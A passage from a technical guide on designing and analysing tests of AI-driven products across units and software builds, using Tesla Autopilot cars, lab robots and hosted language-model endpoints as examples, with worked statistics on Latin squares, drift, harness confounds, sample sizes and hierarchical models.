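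This estimate is noisier than a simple comparison because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 100 independent runs behind each percentage, the 95% margin is about ±14 points, so the update might have helped slightly. With 400 runs each, the margin is about ±7 points and the effect is clearly above zero.

Even then, two cars are a weak basis for blaming the update. If someone knocks the updated car's camera between sessions, the calculation counts the damage as part of the update's effect.

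### A Latin square for the three-car study

A tester with full control over the software could have answered the question that the Tesla study left open by testing the same three cars and three releases over three periods of equal length. In each period, each car would run a different release from the other two, and by the end every car would have run all three. Statisticians call this layout a Latin square. According to teaching material from the University of Southampton, medical researchers use it for trials in which each patient takes several treatments in turn, with the patient and the order of treatment as the rows and columns.

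Each cell below shows the release and an invented number of failures in ten lane-shift runs. The failure counts contain no noise, so the sums are exact.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average for the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 2020.4.1: 2 | 2020.8.1: 2 | 2020.12: 5 | 3 |
| Car 2 | 2020.12: 7 | 2020.4.1: 4 | 2020.8.1: 7 | 6 |
| Car 3 | 2020.8.1: 3 | 2020.12: 3 | 2020.4.1: 3 | 3 |
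| Average for the period | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The averages for the releases are 3 for 2020.4.1, 4 for 2020.8.1 and 5 for 2020.12. Each release ran once on each car and once in each period, so the comparison between releases is fair to all of them. The same is true of the cars and the periods. The model behind it is the formula for a test result with one more term:

result = overall mean + car effect + period effect + build effect + trial noise

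To estimate the effect of a car or a release, the tester subtracts the overall mean from the average for that car or release. The overall mean is 4 failures. Car 2 averages 6, so its estimated effect is +2, and release 2020.12 averages 5, so its estimated effect is +1.

In period 1, Car 2 on release 2020.12 failed five more times than Car 1 on 2020.4.1. The real study made this same comparison, and the square attributes three of the extra failures to the car and two to the release. The periods matter too. Car 3 happened to run the better releases in the worse periods, so it failed three times in every period. If the periods were ignored, the software would seem to have made no difference to that car.

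The plan takes 90 runs per test, compared with 30 in the original study. Testing every combination of car, release and period would take 270.

However, NIST warns that a Latin square assumes there are no interactions, meaning that each release affects every car and every period in the same way. Suppose release 2020.12 fails only on Car 2's newer chip, so that the one cell that combines them has ten failures and the other eight have none. Car 2, release 2020.12 and period 1 would each average 3.3 failures, while the other cars, releases and periods would average zero. The standard calculation would therefore attribute the failures equally to the car, the release and the period. The pattern would be clear from the nine cells, so the tester should always publish them as well as the averages.

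The order of the releases can also matter. In this square, every car that runs 2020.8.1 has just run 2020.4.1, unless it started on 2020.8.1. If a release changes something that persists after the next update, such as a camera calibration, the next release runs with that change. A second square with three more cars and the opposite order (2020.4.1, then 2020.12, then 2020.8.1, and so on around the cycle) would balance this. The tester should also pick the square at random from the 12 possible squares.

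### When owners can't choose or roll back a build

Nobody could run this square on rented Teslas. It requires Car 2 to go from 2020.12 back to 2020.4.1, but according to Tesla's manual, cars can't return to earlier software. Only Car 1's row moves from older to newer releases throughout. Tesla also doesn't send updates on request. A manufacturer could presumably install any release on its own test cars, so a regulator that wants a full square would need the manufacturer's help.

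An outside tester can stagger the updates instead:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | old | new | new |
| Car B | old | old | new |
| Car C | old | old | old |

No car goes back to an earlier release. Cars B and C are the controls when Car A updates, and Car C is the control when Car B updates. This gives two estimates of the update's effect, each from a different car. If failures rise by about ten points both times, a knocked camera is no longer a plausible explanation.

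The tester can delay an installation by rescheduling it on the touchscreen, but has to turn off automatic installation first. Otherwise a car parked at home can install an update at 2 a.m. The tester should also keep the car out of the repair shop, since Tesla may update the software during service. These delays should be short and shouldn't apply to safety fixes. Tesla's warranty doesn't cover harm caused by not installing an update, and some features may stop working without it.

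If the owners agree, the tester can also toss a coin to decide which cars get the Advanced setting. Tesla still controls the timing, but the coin toss keeps the keenest owners from all ending up in one group. When none of this is possible, the best remaining choice is a nested design, in which the tester picks cars by the release they already run.

### Drift and random order

Even a robot with unchanged software can give different results from month to month. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes how a team at Google had two robots move identical foam dice from one bin to another. The robots made about 33,000 attempts over more than five months, with the same software and machine-learning model throughout.

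The team divided the attempts into two-week groups and compared each group's success rate with that of the last two weeks. Nobody had deliberately changed anything, so nearly all the 95% confidence intervals should have included zero difference, but only one did. Someone who thought a new model had arrived every two weeks would have concluded that the one in weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the one in weeks 9 and 10 the worst.

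The drift could have been small. Two weeks of data contained roughly 3,000 attempts, enough to detect a change of two or three percentage points, and a change of that size can easily decide which of two builds looks better. Bose and Kuang point out that more trials would have made the false differences look more convincing, because the intervals would have been narrower. They list bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge as typical causes of drift in robot labs, but do not trace this case to any of them.

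The team then shuffled the same attempts into random groups, and the false differences disappeared. This was bound to happen, because shuffling spreads good and bad weeks evenly over the groups. Still, it confirms that the differences came from the timing of the attempts and not from a mistake in the confidence intervals. The team got similar results on several other tasks.

A tester can get the same protection in advance by interleaving the builds (switching back and forth between them). Suppose two builds are equally good, but the failure rate rises by one percentage point with every run as the light fades. If the tester does ten runs of the old build and then ten of the new one, the new build will look 10 points worse. If the builds alternate, it will look only one point worse. If the tester tosses a coin within each pair of runs to decide which build goes first, the drift will favor neither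 build on average, though it will typically shift the result by about a third of a point in either direction.

Random order also protects against patterns that coincide with alternation. In the highway test of the Tesla study, Bauchwitz and Cummings alternated between the two directions of a road, with five runs each way. If they had also alternated between two builds, each build would have driven in only one direction.

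NIST's *Randomized block designs* gives the general rule as "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." Blocking means comparing builds under matching conditions, such as the same track on the same afternoon. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) does both with a two-armed robot. For each starting arrangement of the objects, the researchers run all the versions of the software in random order before moving on to the next. The operator doesn't know which version is running, so their expectations can't affect how they set up or score a run.

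The analysis must account for the matching. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) warns that a statistical test can raise too many false alarms if it ignores how the trials share their starting conditions. One simple remedy in the paper is to keep one randomly chosen result from each arrangement and discard the rest. With three builds and 30 arrangements, this leaves about ten of each build's 30 results, so a method designed for matched data usually makes better use of the runs.

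Frequently switching builds is impractical in cars. Some Tesla updates take about 30 minutes to install, and the car can't be driven during that time, so 20 switches would take ten hours even if Tesla allowed them. The Latin square therefore uses whole periods. A tester can still interleave the cars by sending each around the track in turn on the same afternoon. This would avoid the problem in the Tesla study, where the test day changed with the car.

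Some conditions are hard to hold constant but easy to measure. In the lane-departure test, the driver had to nudge the wheel by hand, and the nudges ranged from 0.7 to 7.9 degrees. Bauchwitz and Cummings measured them all from the video and found that the averages for the three cars, between 4.1 and 4.4 degrees, did not differ significantly. Differences in the nudges are therefore unlikely to explain why the cars responded differently.

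### Hosted models and the reference deployment

For a hosted model, the evaluator usually can't install a different build on the provider's servers, and so can't run a true crossed design. In place of a control unit, the evaluator can use a reference deployment whose build they keep fixed. If an endpoint's score falls by eight points between two months while the reference's score stays level, the cause is probably in the endpoint. If both scores fall by eight points, the evaluator's test has probably changed.

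The reference is also a build that somebody had to choose. Artificial Analysis runs its copies with the settings recommended by the developers of the model and the serving software. For Muse Spark Open, it also had to patch the code that reads tool calls. Without that patch, the reference could have been faulty, which would make every other copy look better than it is.

Li and colleagues found that a hosted model's behavior depends partly on when customers call it, so the evaluator should send requests to all the endpoints in the same period. A good routine is to send one question to every endpoint and the reference within a few minutes, in random order, before going on to the next. If the evaluator tests one host on a busy Monday and another on a quiet Sunday, a difference between them may come from the day rather than the host. The reference can't correct for this, because it has no other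 customers and never gets crowded.

### The harness as a confound

The *harness* is the evaluator's test code, prompts and scoring rules. It should be the same for every endpoint. Otherwise the evaluator can mistake a difference between two tests for a difference between two providers.

The same standard benchmark can be run with very different settings. Epoch AI compared four popular programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. The programs also word the instructions differently, and some add a system prompt.

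For a simple test and a modern reasoning model, this may matter little. Epoch AI found a range of 74% to 80% for gpt-oss-120b, a difference of only about 12 questions that wasn't statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents the same range as evidence that the settings change the score, without mentioning significance. An evaluator who saw 74% from one host and 80% from another could make the same mistake by treating the gap as evidence that the hosts differ.

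The effect is larger when the model acts as an agent. The *scaffold* is the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools and runs its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both figures are larger than most of the gaps between hosts in the Endpoint Accuracy Index.

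Suppose Host A scores 70% with one scaffold and Host B scores 58% with another. The evaluator can separate the effects of host and scaffold by testing each host with both scaffolds. If Host A scores 59% with the second scaffold and Host B scores 69% with the first, then the scaffolds differ by 11 points and the hosts by only one.

The route to the model is also part of the harness. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on the agent test tau-bench differ by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one most hosts support. When Epoch AI reached GLM-4.6 at the host Fireworks through OpenRouter, it got traffic errors and incomplete answers. When it called Fireworks directly, the model scored around 80%, among the best results in the chart The Decoder describes. An evaluator who had used only OpenRouter could have blamed the host for problems that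 arose on the route to it. In another case, the reasoning setting wasn't passed correctly from OpenRouter to Amazon's service, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

Epoch AI's own comparison of hosts on tau-bench has a related flaw. In this test, a second model plays the customer the agent must help. Epoch AI used GLM-4.6 for both roles and changed the host of both together. A bad host could therefore lower the score both by making the agent worse and by making the customer confusing. Running the customer on a reference deployment would have kept the test the same for every host.

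Artificial Analysis keeps its test suite at fixed versions but uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint supports, so some settings vary between endpoints. That is sensible for an index that compares what customers can get, but a low score can then reflect a limit on the endpoint's settings or a fault in how it runs the model.

A fixed harness sometimes has to change. Version 1.1 of the index corrected the answer key for two long-document questions and introduced a new grading model. If both questions are among the 25 in the index, the corrections alone could move a score on that test by up to eight points. After such a change, the evaluator should regrade the saved responses, or rerun the reference and all the endpoints, before comparing new results with old ones.

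### Confounds that survive a build swap

Two units running the same build can still differ, and some differences between units vary with the software even in a careful design.

*Calibration* is the most awkward of these for cars. According to Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras*, a Model 3 has to drive about 20 to 25 miles to calibrate its cameras, and sometimes has to recalibrate them after a software update. An updated car may therefore have both new software and a new calibration, while its control has neither. Features such as lane-departure avoidance and automatic emergency braking don't work until a required calibration is complete, so a tester who starts before then could record an unavailable feature as a failure.

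The tester can deal with this by clearing the calibration on both cars before each session and driving both until the touchscreen shows that calibration is complete. Repairs need the same care. Tesla's *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot* warns that a Model S may behave in unwanted ways on Autopilot if a mechanic moves a camera and leaves the old calibration data in place. That fault could stay with the car through several releases and would look like a unit effect.

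Calibration might also have affected Car 2's behavior, which would fit the car's recent update and slight improvement over the runs. But Autopilot engaged, which suggests that its software had registered the cameras as ready. Current manuals also may not describe the 2020 software.

*Wear* is a particular problem for robots. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same command can have a different result as gripper pads wear down, a camera mount shifts or a motor heats up. A control unit or a Latin square removes drift that affects all the units equally, but not the effect of a loose camera mount on one robot. If that robot runs its newest build last, the mount's effect will be mistaken for the build's. Where rollback is possible, the tester can finish by rerunning the first build. If the original score doesn't return, the robot has changed. *Physical AI* recommends repairing and recalibrating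 a loose mount, since retraining the model on every such change could teach it to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

*Stored user data* can also outlast an update. Cars keep their owners' settings, and Bauchwitz and Cummings couldn't set all three to the same acceleration mode, partly because the available options differed. They recorded the same version of the navigation maps in every test, so outdated maps are unlikely to explain Car 2's results. With a chatbot, the equivalents are saved memories, earlier conversations and account settings. An evaluator should use a new account for each series of tests and start every trial in an empty conversation.

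Chip generation limits which builds a unit can run. Tesla often leaves Hardware 3 cars out of newer Full Self-Driving updates because their computers lack the processing power and memory, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Updates Owner's Manual*. A table of results by build and chip then has empty cells, and no analysis can show how the newest build would perform on the older chip. The tester should compare builds within each chip generation.

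Even when a release runs on both chips, swapping it between cars leaves each chip in its own car. In the Latin square above, Car 2's two extra failures would combine the effects of its newer chip, its all-wheel drive and any fault in that particular car. To tell a weakness of the chip from a defect in Car 2, the tester would need several cars with each chip.

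## How many units to test, and how many trials on each

The number of cars a tester needs depends on how much the cars differ from each other, how much each car varies from run to run, and what the result is for. Estimating a fleet's average, for example, takes a different plan from looking for rare bad cars.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a tester picks k units at random, all on the same build, runs n trials on each and averages all the results. Each result is the overall mean plus a unit effect plus trial noise. The average therefore contains k separate unit effects and k × n separate pieces of noise. Averaging independent values divides their variance by the number of values, so:

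variance of the average = between-unit variance / k + within-unit variance / (k × n)

The number of trials per unit, n, appears only in the second term. Every trial on a unit includes the same unit effect, so more trials on that unit can't average the effect out, and only testing more units can.

In an invented example, a product's units fail 10% of their trials on average, with a standard deviation between units of 10 percentage points. Most units fail rarely and a few fail often. The between-unit variance is 10² = 100. If a failure counts as 100 and a success as 0, one trial on a randomly chosen unit has a variance of 10 × 90 = 900. Subtracting the between-unit variance leaves a within-unit variance of 800.

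| Plan | Total trials | Between-unit term | Within-unit term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units, 10 trials each | 30 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 | 800 / 30 = 26.7 | 7.7 points |
| 3 units, 1,000 trials each | 3,000 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 | 800 / 3,000 = 0.3 | 5.8 points |
| 30 units, 1 trial each | 30 | 100 / 30 = 3.3 | 800 / 30 = 26.7 | 5.5 points |

The standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of the sum of the two terms. Running a hundred times as many trials on the same three units lowers it from 7.7 points to 5.8, and further trials on those units would lower it very little. Testing thirty units once each gives a slightly smaller standard error with 1% as many trials.

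### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between units and not within them. In the example it is 100 / 900, or 0.11. It determines the *design effect*, the factor by which repeated trials on the same units inflate the variance compared with independent trials:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten trials per unit, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.11 = 2, so 30 trials on three units give as much information as 15 independent trials. With 1,000 trials per unit, the design effect is 112, so 3,000 trials on three units give only as much information as 27 independent trials.

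If results from the same unit have a correlation of zero, it doesn't matter which unit a trial runs on. If the correlation is 1, a unit always gives the same result, so one trial per unit is enough. In the 2020 Tesla study, each car did the same thing at the cones in all ten of its runs, so the 30 runs gave no more information about the average than one run per car would have.

Language model tests have the same problem when their questions are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Treating each passage as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.44 points, under the usual formula, to 1.34. That is a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has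 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

*evalci* (2026) is a Python library that implements Miller's methods. It attributes the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage.

Cars or endpoints can also serve as the clusters, but Miller's formula needs many of them. With three units and equal numbers of trials, it gives a standard error about 18% smaller than treating the three unit averages as three data points does. Using the unit averages is simpler and better for small samples.

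Two tests with the same average can have very different correlations. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models scored about 83%. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other has questions about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, and their scores varied more from question to question. Adding new table problems would therefore help more than repeating the existing ones.

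The questions are also a sample, and when every endpoint answers the same ones, adding endpoints doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. In that case, a 250-question test has a standard error of at least 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Much of that error cancels out when endpoints are compared with each other.

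Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the number of repeats needed. In the evenly spread case with true-or-false questions, this would remove the noise between repeats but triple the variance between questions, because the model would always get a given question right or always get it wrong. The total variance of a single run would stay the same, and repeats could no longer reduce it.

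### Why three units give such wide intervals

A tester has to estimate the true variances from the same few units. To allow for this, the 95% interval uses the same t multiplier as the Endpoint Accuracy Index, but with the number of units in place of the number of repeats. The multiplier is 4.30 for three units and 2.05 for 30. If the estimates matched the true values in the example, three units with ten trials each would give a margin of 4.30 × 7.7 = 33 points, and 30 units with one trial each would give a margin of 11 points.

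A margin of 33 points around a failure rate of 10% includes impossible negative rates, a sign that the formula is crude for such a small sample. But even with a better formula, we could learn little about a fleet from only three cars.

Testing only a few units gives an even less reliable estimate of the variance itself. The table shows how far the true standard deviation could be from the observed one, with 95% confidence, if the units' averages are normally distributed.

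| Units | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times the observed one | 6.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.80 times | 1.3 times |

If three cars' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the fleet's true standard deviation could be from 2.6 to 31 points. Three cars that behave alike are therefore weak evidence that a fleet is uniform. A tester who mainly wants to know how much units vary should test at least ten.

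### Rare bad units

If a share b of all units is bad, the chance that k randomly chosen units are all good is (1 − b)^k. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding no bad units:

upper bound on the bad share = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Units tested, none bad | 95% upper bound on the bad share | Chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of units |
|---|---|---|
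| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

If 299 randomly chosen units are tested and none is bad, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all units are bad. For large samples with no bad units, dividing 3 by the number of units tested gives almost the same upper limit.

We learn little more about the fleet from finding one bad unit among three tested, as in the Tesla study, because the 95% interval for the share of bad units runs from about 1% to 91%.

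These bounds assume that the test always exposes a bad unit. If a fault is intermittent, one trial can miss it, so the number of trials per unit matters more here than it does for estimating the average. Suppose a bad car fails 20% of its runs and a good car never fails. If 30 cars make one run each without a failure, up to 47% of the fleet could still be bad. If they make ten runs each without a failure, the bound drops to 11%, because a bad car has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Testing 30 units once each, the best plan for estimating the average, is therefore a poor way to find intermittent faults.

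The bounds also require a random sample. Ten cars from one rental company may share a repair shop, and ten endpoints may run the same serving software.

### Official numbers of units

Emissions regulators have to judge large fleets from a few vehicles, and they have turned these trade-offs into fixed rules. For heavy-vehicle engines, *Annex II Conformity of In-Service Engines or Vehicles* (2020) sets out an EU procedure that starts with at least three engines. The tester adds one engine at a time until the number of failures is low enough to pass the whole engine family or high enough to fail it.

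| Engines tested | Family passes with at most | Family fails with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no pass possible | 3 failures |
| 4 or 5 | 0 failures | 4 failures |
| 6 or 7 | 1 failure | 4 failures |
| 8 or 9 | 2 failures | 4 failures |
| 10 | 3 failures | 4 failures |

The procedure is meant to pass a family 90% of the time if 20% of its engines are defective, and 10% of the time if 60% are. The limits in the table roughly achieve this. Under these limits, a family with 40% defective engines would pass about 44% of the time.

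The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), a draft of the rules for cars and vans, has a similar procedure with three to ten vehicles. Its chart for newer vehicle types is more lenient, and a family can pass even if five of ten vehicles fail. By that chart alone, a family in which 60% of vehicles exceed the limit would pass about a third of the time.

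The draft partly makes up for this with a severity rule, which fails the whole sample if one vehicle emits 2.5 times the limit or two emit 1.3 times the limit. The draft also counts only a vehicle's first valid test of each type, so n is 1 in the variance formula and every additional result has to come from another vehicle. This also stops a tester from repeating a failed test until the vehicle passes.

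The Euro 7 rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) have applied to new car types since 29 November 2026. They take most of their procedure from a UN regulation but specify how many samples a manufacturer needs for the basic laboratory test: one for a family with up to 100,000 registrations a year, two for up to 200,000, and three for a larger family. The vehicle types in each sample must account for at least 20% of the family's registrations. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026), will change the annex on these checks from January 2028.

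The precision of an average depends on how many units the tester examines and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, unless the sample is a large part of it. This is why a family of a million cars needs no more samples than one of 250,000. The second and third samples are useful mainly because those vehicles must come from different climates or kinds of use.

A safety evaluator shouldn't copy these numbers. Pollution adds up over a fleet, so a few dirty engines matter little if the rest are clean, but a car that steers into roadworks is just as dangerous if nine others avoid them. Adding units one by one and treating one extreme result as a failure are still worth copying.

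### Choosing the numbers

A tester can plan a study in five steps.

1. Run a small pilot. Suppose five cars make ten runs each and fail 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 times.
2. Estimate both variances. For each car, multiply the failure rate by the success rate, in percent, and then by 10/9 to correct for the small number of runs. The average over the five cars is the within-unit variance, here 822. The variance of the five failure rates is 200, but part of that is trial noise, so subtract 822 / 10. The remaining 118 is the between-unit variance. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the pilot was too small to detect any difference between the cars.
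3. Set the precision, based on the decision that depends on the result. If a failure rate of 20% would lead to a recall and the pilot suggests 10%, a margin of 10 points is about the widest that would be useful.
4. Choose the number of trials per unit by cost, and then the number of units that gives the required margin.
5. Recalculate the variances during the main test, and add units if they turn out larger than in the pilot.

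A standard formula for the fourth step gives the cheapest number of trials per unit:

n = √(cost of a unit / cost of a trial × within-unit variance / between-unit variance)

Suppose renting and preparing a car costs $300 and each run costs $12. With the variances of 800 and 100 from the earlier example, which are close to the pilot's, the formula gives √(25 × 8), or about 14 runs per car. The table shows the cost of achieving a margin of 10 points with different numbers of runs per car.

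| Runs per car | Cars needed | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | $11,900 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 | $4,700 |
| 14 | 9 | 126 | $4,200 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | $10,500 |

The exact number of runs isn't critical, since anything from 9 to 15 runs per car costs between $4,000 and $4,400. Testing three cars could never achieve this margin, because even unlimited runs would leave it at about 25 points.

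The fifth step matters because the plan is much more sensitive to the between-unit variance, which the pilot estimates poorly. If the true standard deviation between cars is 20 points rather than 10, the tester needs about 20 cars with 14 runs each.

Comparing two builds takes more cars. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models, and it carries over to units:

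number needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / (smallest difference that matters)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a tester wants to detect a 10-point difference between builds with ten runs per car on each build. If each build runs on a separate set of cars, the variance of the difference is 2 × (100 + 800 / 10) = 360, and the formula gives 29 cars per build. If the same cars run both builds and changing the build shifts every car's result equally, the between-unit variance cancels out and 13 cars are enough.

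In his example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Under his stated assumptions, the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct number is about 727.

### When to stop adding trials or units

The tester can also decide how many trials to run as the results come in. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends starting with a minimum number of runs and adding more until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a similar rule for mathematics benchmarks, with a target width set in advance.

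For pass-or-fail results, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. An interval 10 percentage points wide takes 35 trials for an endpoint that never fails and 381 for one that fails half the time. Running the same number of trials on both would waste trials on the first or leave the second poorly measured.

This rule sets only the number of trials on one unit. It can also set the number of units if the tester calculates the interval from the units' averages, but the minimum should then be about ten units. Three units can easily have similar averages by chance, which makes the interval look narrow and ends the test too early.

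### Sampling by build

If the tester knows which builds are in use, the sample should include units from each one, which statisticians call *stratifying*. Suppose half of a fleet of cars runs a build that averages 60 points, the other half runs one that averages 80, and scores of cars on the same build have a standard deviation of 5. Six cars picked at random from the whole fleet give a standard error of 4.6 points, ignoring trial noise, because the sample may include too many cars from one build. Picking three cars at random from each build reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. Without stratifying, the tester would need 30 cars to get the same standard error.

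To get a fleet average, testers weight each build's result by its share of the fleet. If only 5% of cars run the newest release, that release should count for 5% of the average but get more than 5% of the test cars. Each build needs at least two test cars, because testers can't estimate how much cars on the same build differ from a single car.

### Testing every endpoint

A popular open-weight model may have only 5 to 25 endpoints, and adding one often costs little more than opening an account. An evaluator can often test them all. The between-unit term then disappears, because no endpoints are left out. For a partial sample, the term shrinks in proportion to the share of endpoints that remain untested:

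variance of the average = (1 − share tested) × between-unit variance / k + within-unit variance / (k × n)

If a model has 16 endpoints and the same variances of 100 between endpoints and 800 between trials, ten trials on each of eight endpoints give a standard error of 4.0 points. Using the same 80 trials to test all 16 endpoints five times each reduces it to 3.2 points. Testing every endpoint also identifies the bad ones, which matters more than the average to a customer who will use only one.

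The technical report behind NIST's summary (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across all similar questions. Likewise, an evaluator who tests every endpoint gets a precise result for those endpoints, but the margin of error is wider if the result is meant to cover a new host.

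### Hierarchical models

Ten trials on a unit give only a rough estimate for that unit. A hierarchical model improves it by borrowing strength from the others. It treats the units' true rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and pulls each unit's estimate towards the overall mean. In the simplest version, the weight on the unit's own result is:

weight = between-unit variance / (between-unit variance + within-unit variance / n)

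With variances of 100 and 800 and ten trials, the weight is 100 / 180, or 0.56. If a unit fails four times in ten and the overall mean is 10%, its estimate is 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 10 = 27%. With 100 trials and the same 40% failure rate, the weight would be 0.93 and the estimate 38%, because the model moves a unit's estimate less toward the overall mean when the unit has more data.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 results per group. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance halfway between the two domains. An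 evaluator who has run 1,000 trials on one endpoint and 100 on each of the others could use the same kind of model, so that the first endpoint doesn't count ten times as much as each of the others.

A hierarchical model doesn't make up for having few units, however. It still requires an estimate of how much units differ, and if there is too little data for that, the answer comes largely from the *prior*, the analyst's assumption before seeing any results. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior implies that the standard deviation between domains is probably below about 5 percentage points. The two domains were 37 points apart, and the data outweighed the prior only because each domain had thousands of answers. With three cars and ten runs each, the same prior could make very different cars look alike. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a prior at least makes the assumption explicit,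 so others can challenge it. An analyst with few units should fit the model with several priors and report how much the answer changes.

Luettgau and colleagues also count two systems as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. This is risky when one unit has few trials. A car that fails once in ten runs has an interval from roughly 2% to 40%. A car that fails 300 times in 1,000 runs has an interval of about 27% to 33%, so the rule would call the two equivalent. To establish that two units perform alike, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the interval for the difference excludes differences that large.

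Keller and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check.

A defective unit can badly violate the common assumption that units vary smoothly around a shared mean. With the variances above, a car that failed ten runs out of ten, as Car 2 did at the cones, would get an estimated failure rate of only 60%. That is reasonable if the ten failures were partly bad luck, but far too low if the car has a broken camera. The tester should look at each unit's raw results before accepting the pooled estimate.

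## What the results say about units and builds not tested

Test results describe the units tested, on the builds they ran that day. Most readers want to know about other units or builds, such as the car they are about to rent or next month's release. A tester could make four kinds of claim from the same data, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
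| The units tested | These three cars steer around the cones | Repeated trials and a build log |
| Other units on the same build | Cars on this release steer around the cones | A random sample of cars on the release, and an estimate of how much they differ |
| The whole fleet as it stands | Model 3s on the road today steer around the cones | Results for every common build, and the share of the fleet on each |
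| Future builds | Model 3s will still steer around the cones after the next update | A new test, or good evidence that the update left this behavior alone |

The 2020 Tesla study supports only the narrowest of these claims well. Car 2 headed for the cones in all ten runs, which is clear enough without a statistical test. But only one car ran release 2020.12 on the track, so the study is very weak evidence about other cars with that release. Bauchwitz and Cummings don't report how many Model 3s ran each release, so we can't calculate a figure for the fleet from their results. They also couldn't test releases that Tesla hadn't written yet.

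### Fixed and random factors

A *factor* is anything that varies in a test, such as the car, the build or the question. Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the cars, builds or questions in the test, and *random* if these stand for a larger group. The same cars can be fixed for one purpose and random for another. A rental company that owns three Tesla Model 3s and tests all of them can treat them as fixed, but a regulator who wants to use the same tests to learn about every Model 3 has to treat them as random.

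The standard error depends on whether the conclusion covers only the tested units or the whole product. In the earlier example of three units with 1,000 trials each, the standard error for the whole product was 5.8 points, almost all of it from differences between units. If the conclusion covers only those three units, these differences no longer contribute, and the standard error is 0.5 points. A tester who reported 0.5 points for a claim about the whole product would make the result look 11 times as precise as it is.

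The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in a 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would test a limited set of words on a group of people and then draw conclusions about words in general. Clark argued that the test words were a sample of the words the researchers could have used, and that another sample might have given a different result (summarized in seminar slides by Schuurman, 2011).

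Clark's remedy uses the F statistic, which is larger when the evidence for an effect is stronger. The researcher calculates it once with people as the random factor (F₁) and once with words as the random factor (F₂), then combines the two:

minF′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

A tester who compares two builds on 20 cars in 20 road situations could use the same formula, with cars in place of people and situations in place of words. Suppose F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 6. Both exceed the significance threshold of about 4.4, but minF′ is 48 / 14 = 3.4, below its own threshold of about 4.1. The tester therefore can't yet claim that the builds differ across cars and situations in general. Schuurman's slides show a similar case from real data, where an effect was significant by F₁ and borderline by F₂ but had a p-value of 0.195 by minF′.

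The harm from the mistake depends on how much the words, or the cars, differ. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But minF′ has the opposite fault of being very conservative when the words hardly differ.

Matching the words across conditions also greatly reduces the false alarms, according to a counterargument in Schuurman's slides. The equivalent for cars is running both builds on the same cars, as in a crossed design.

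### Many trials on one unit

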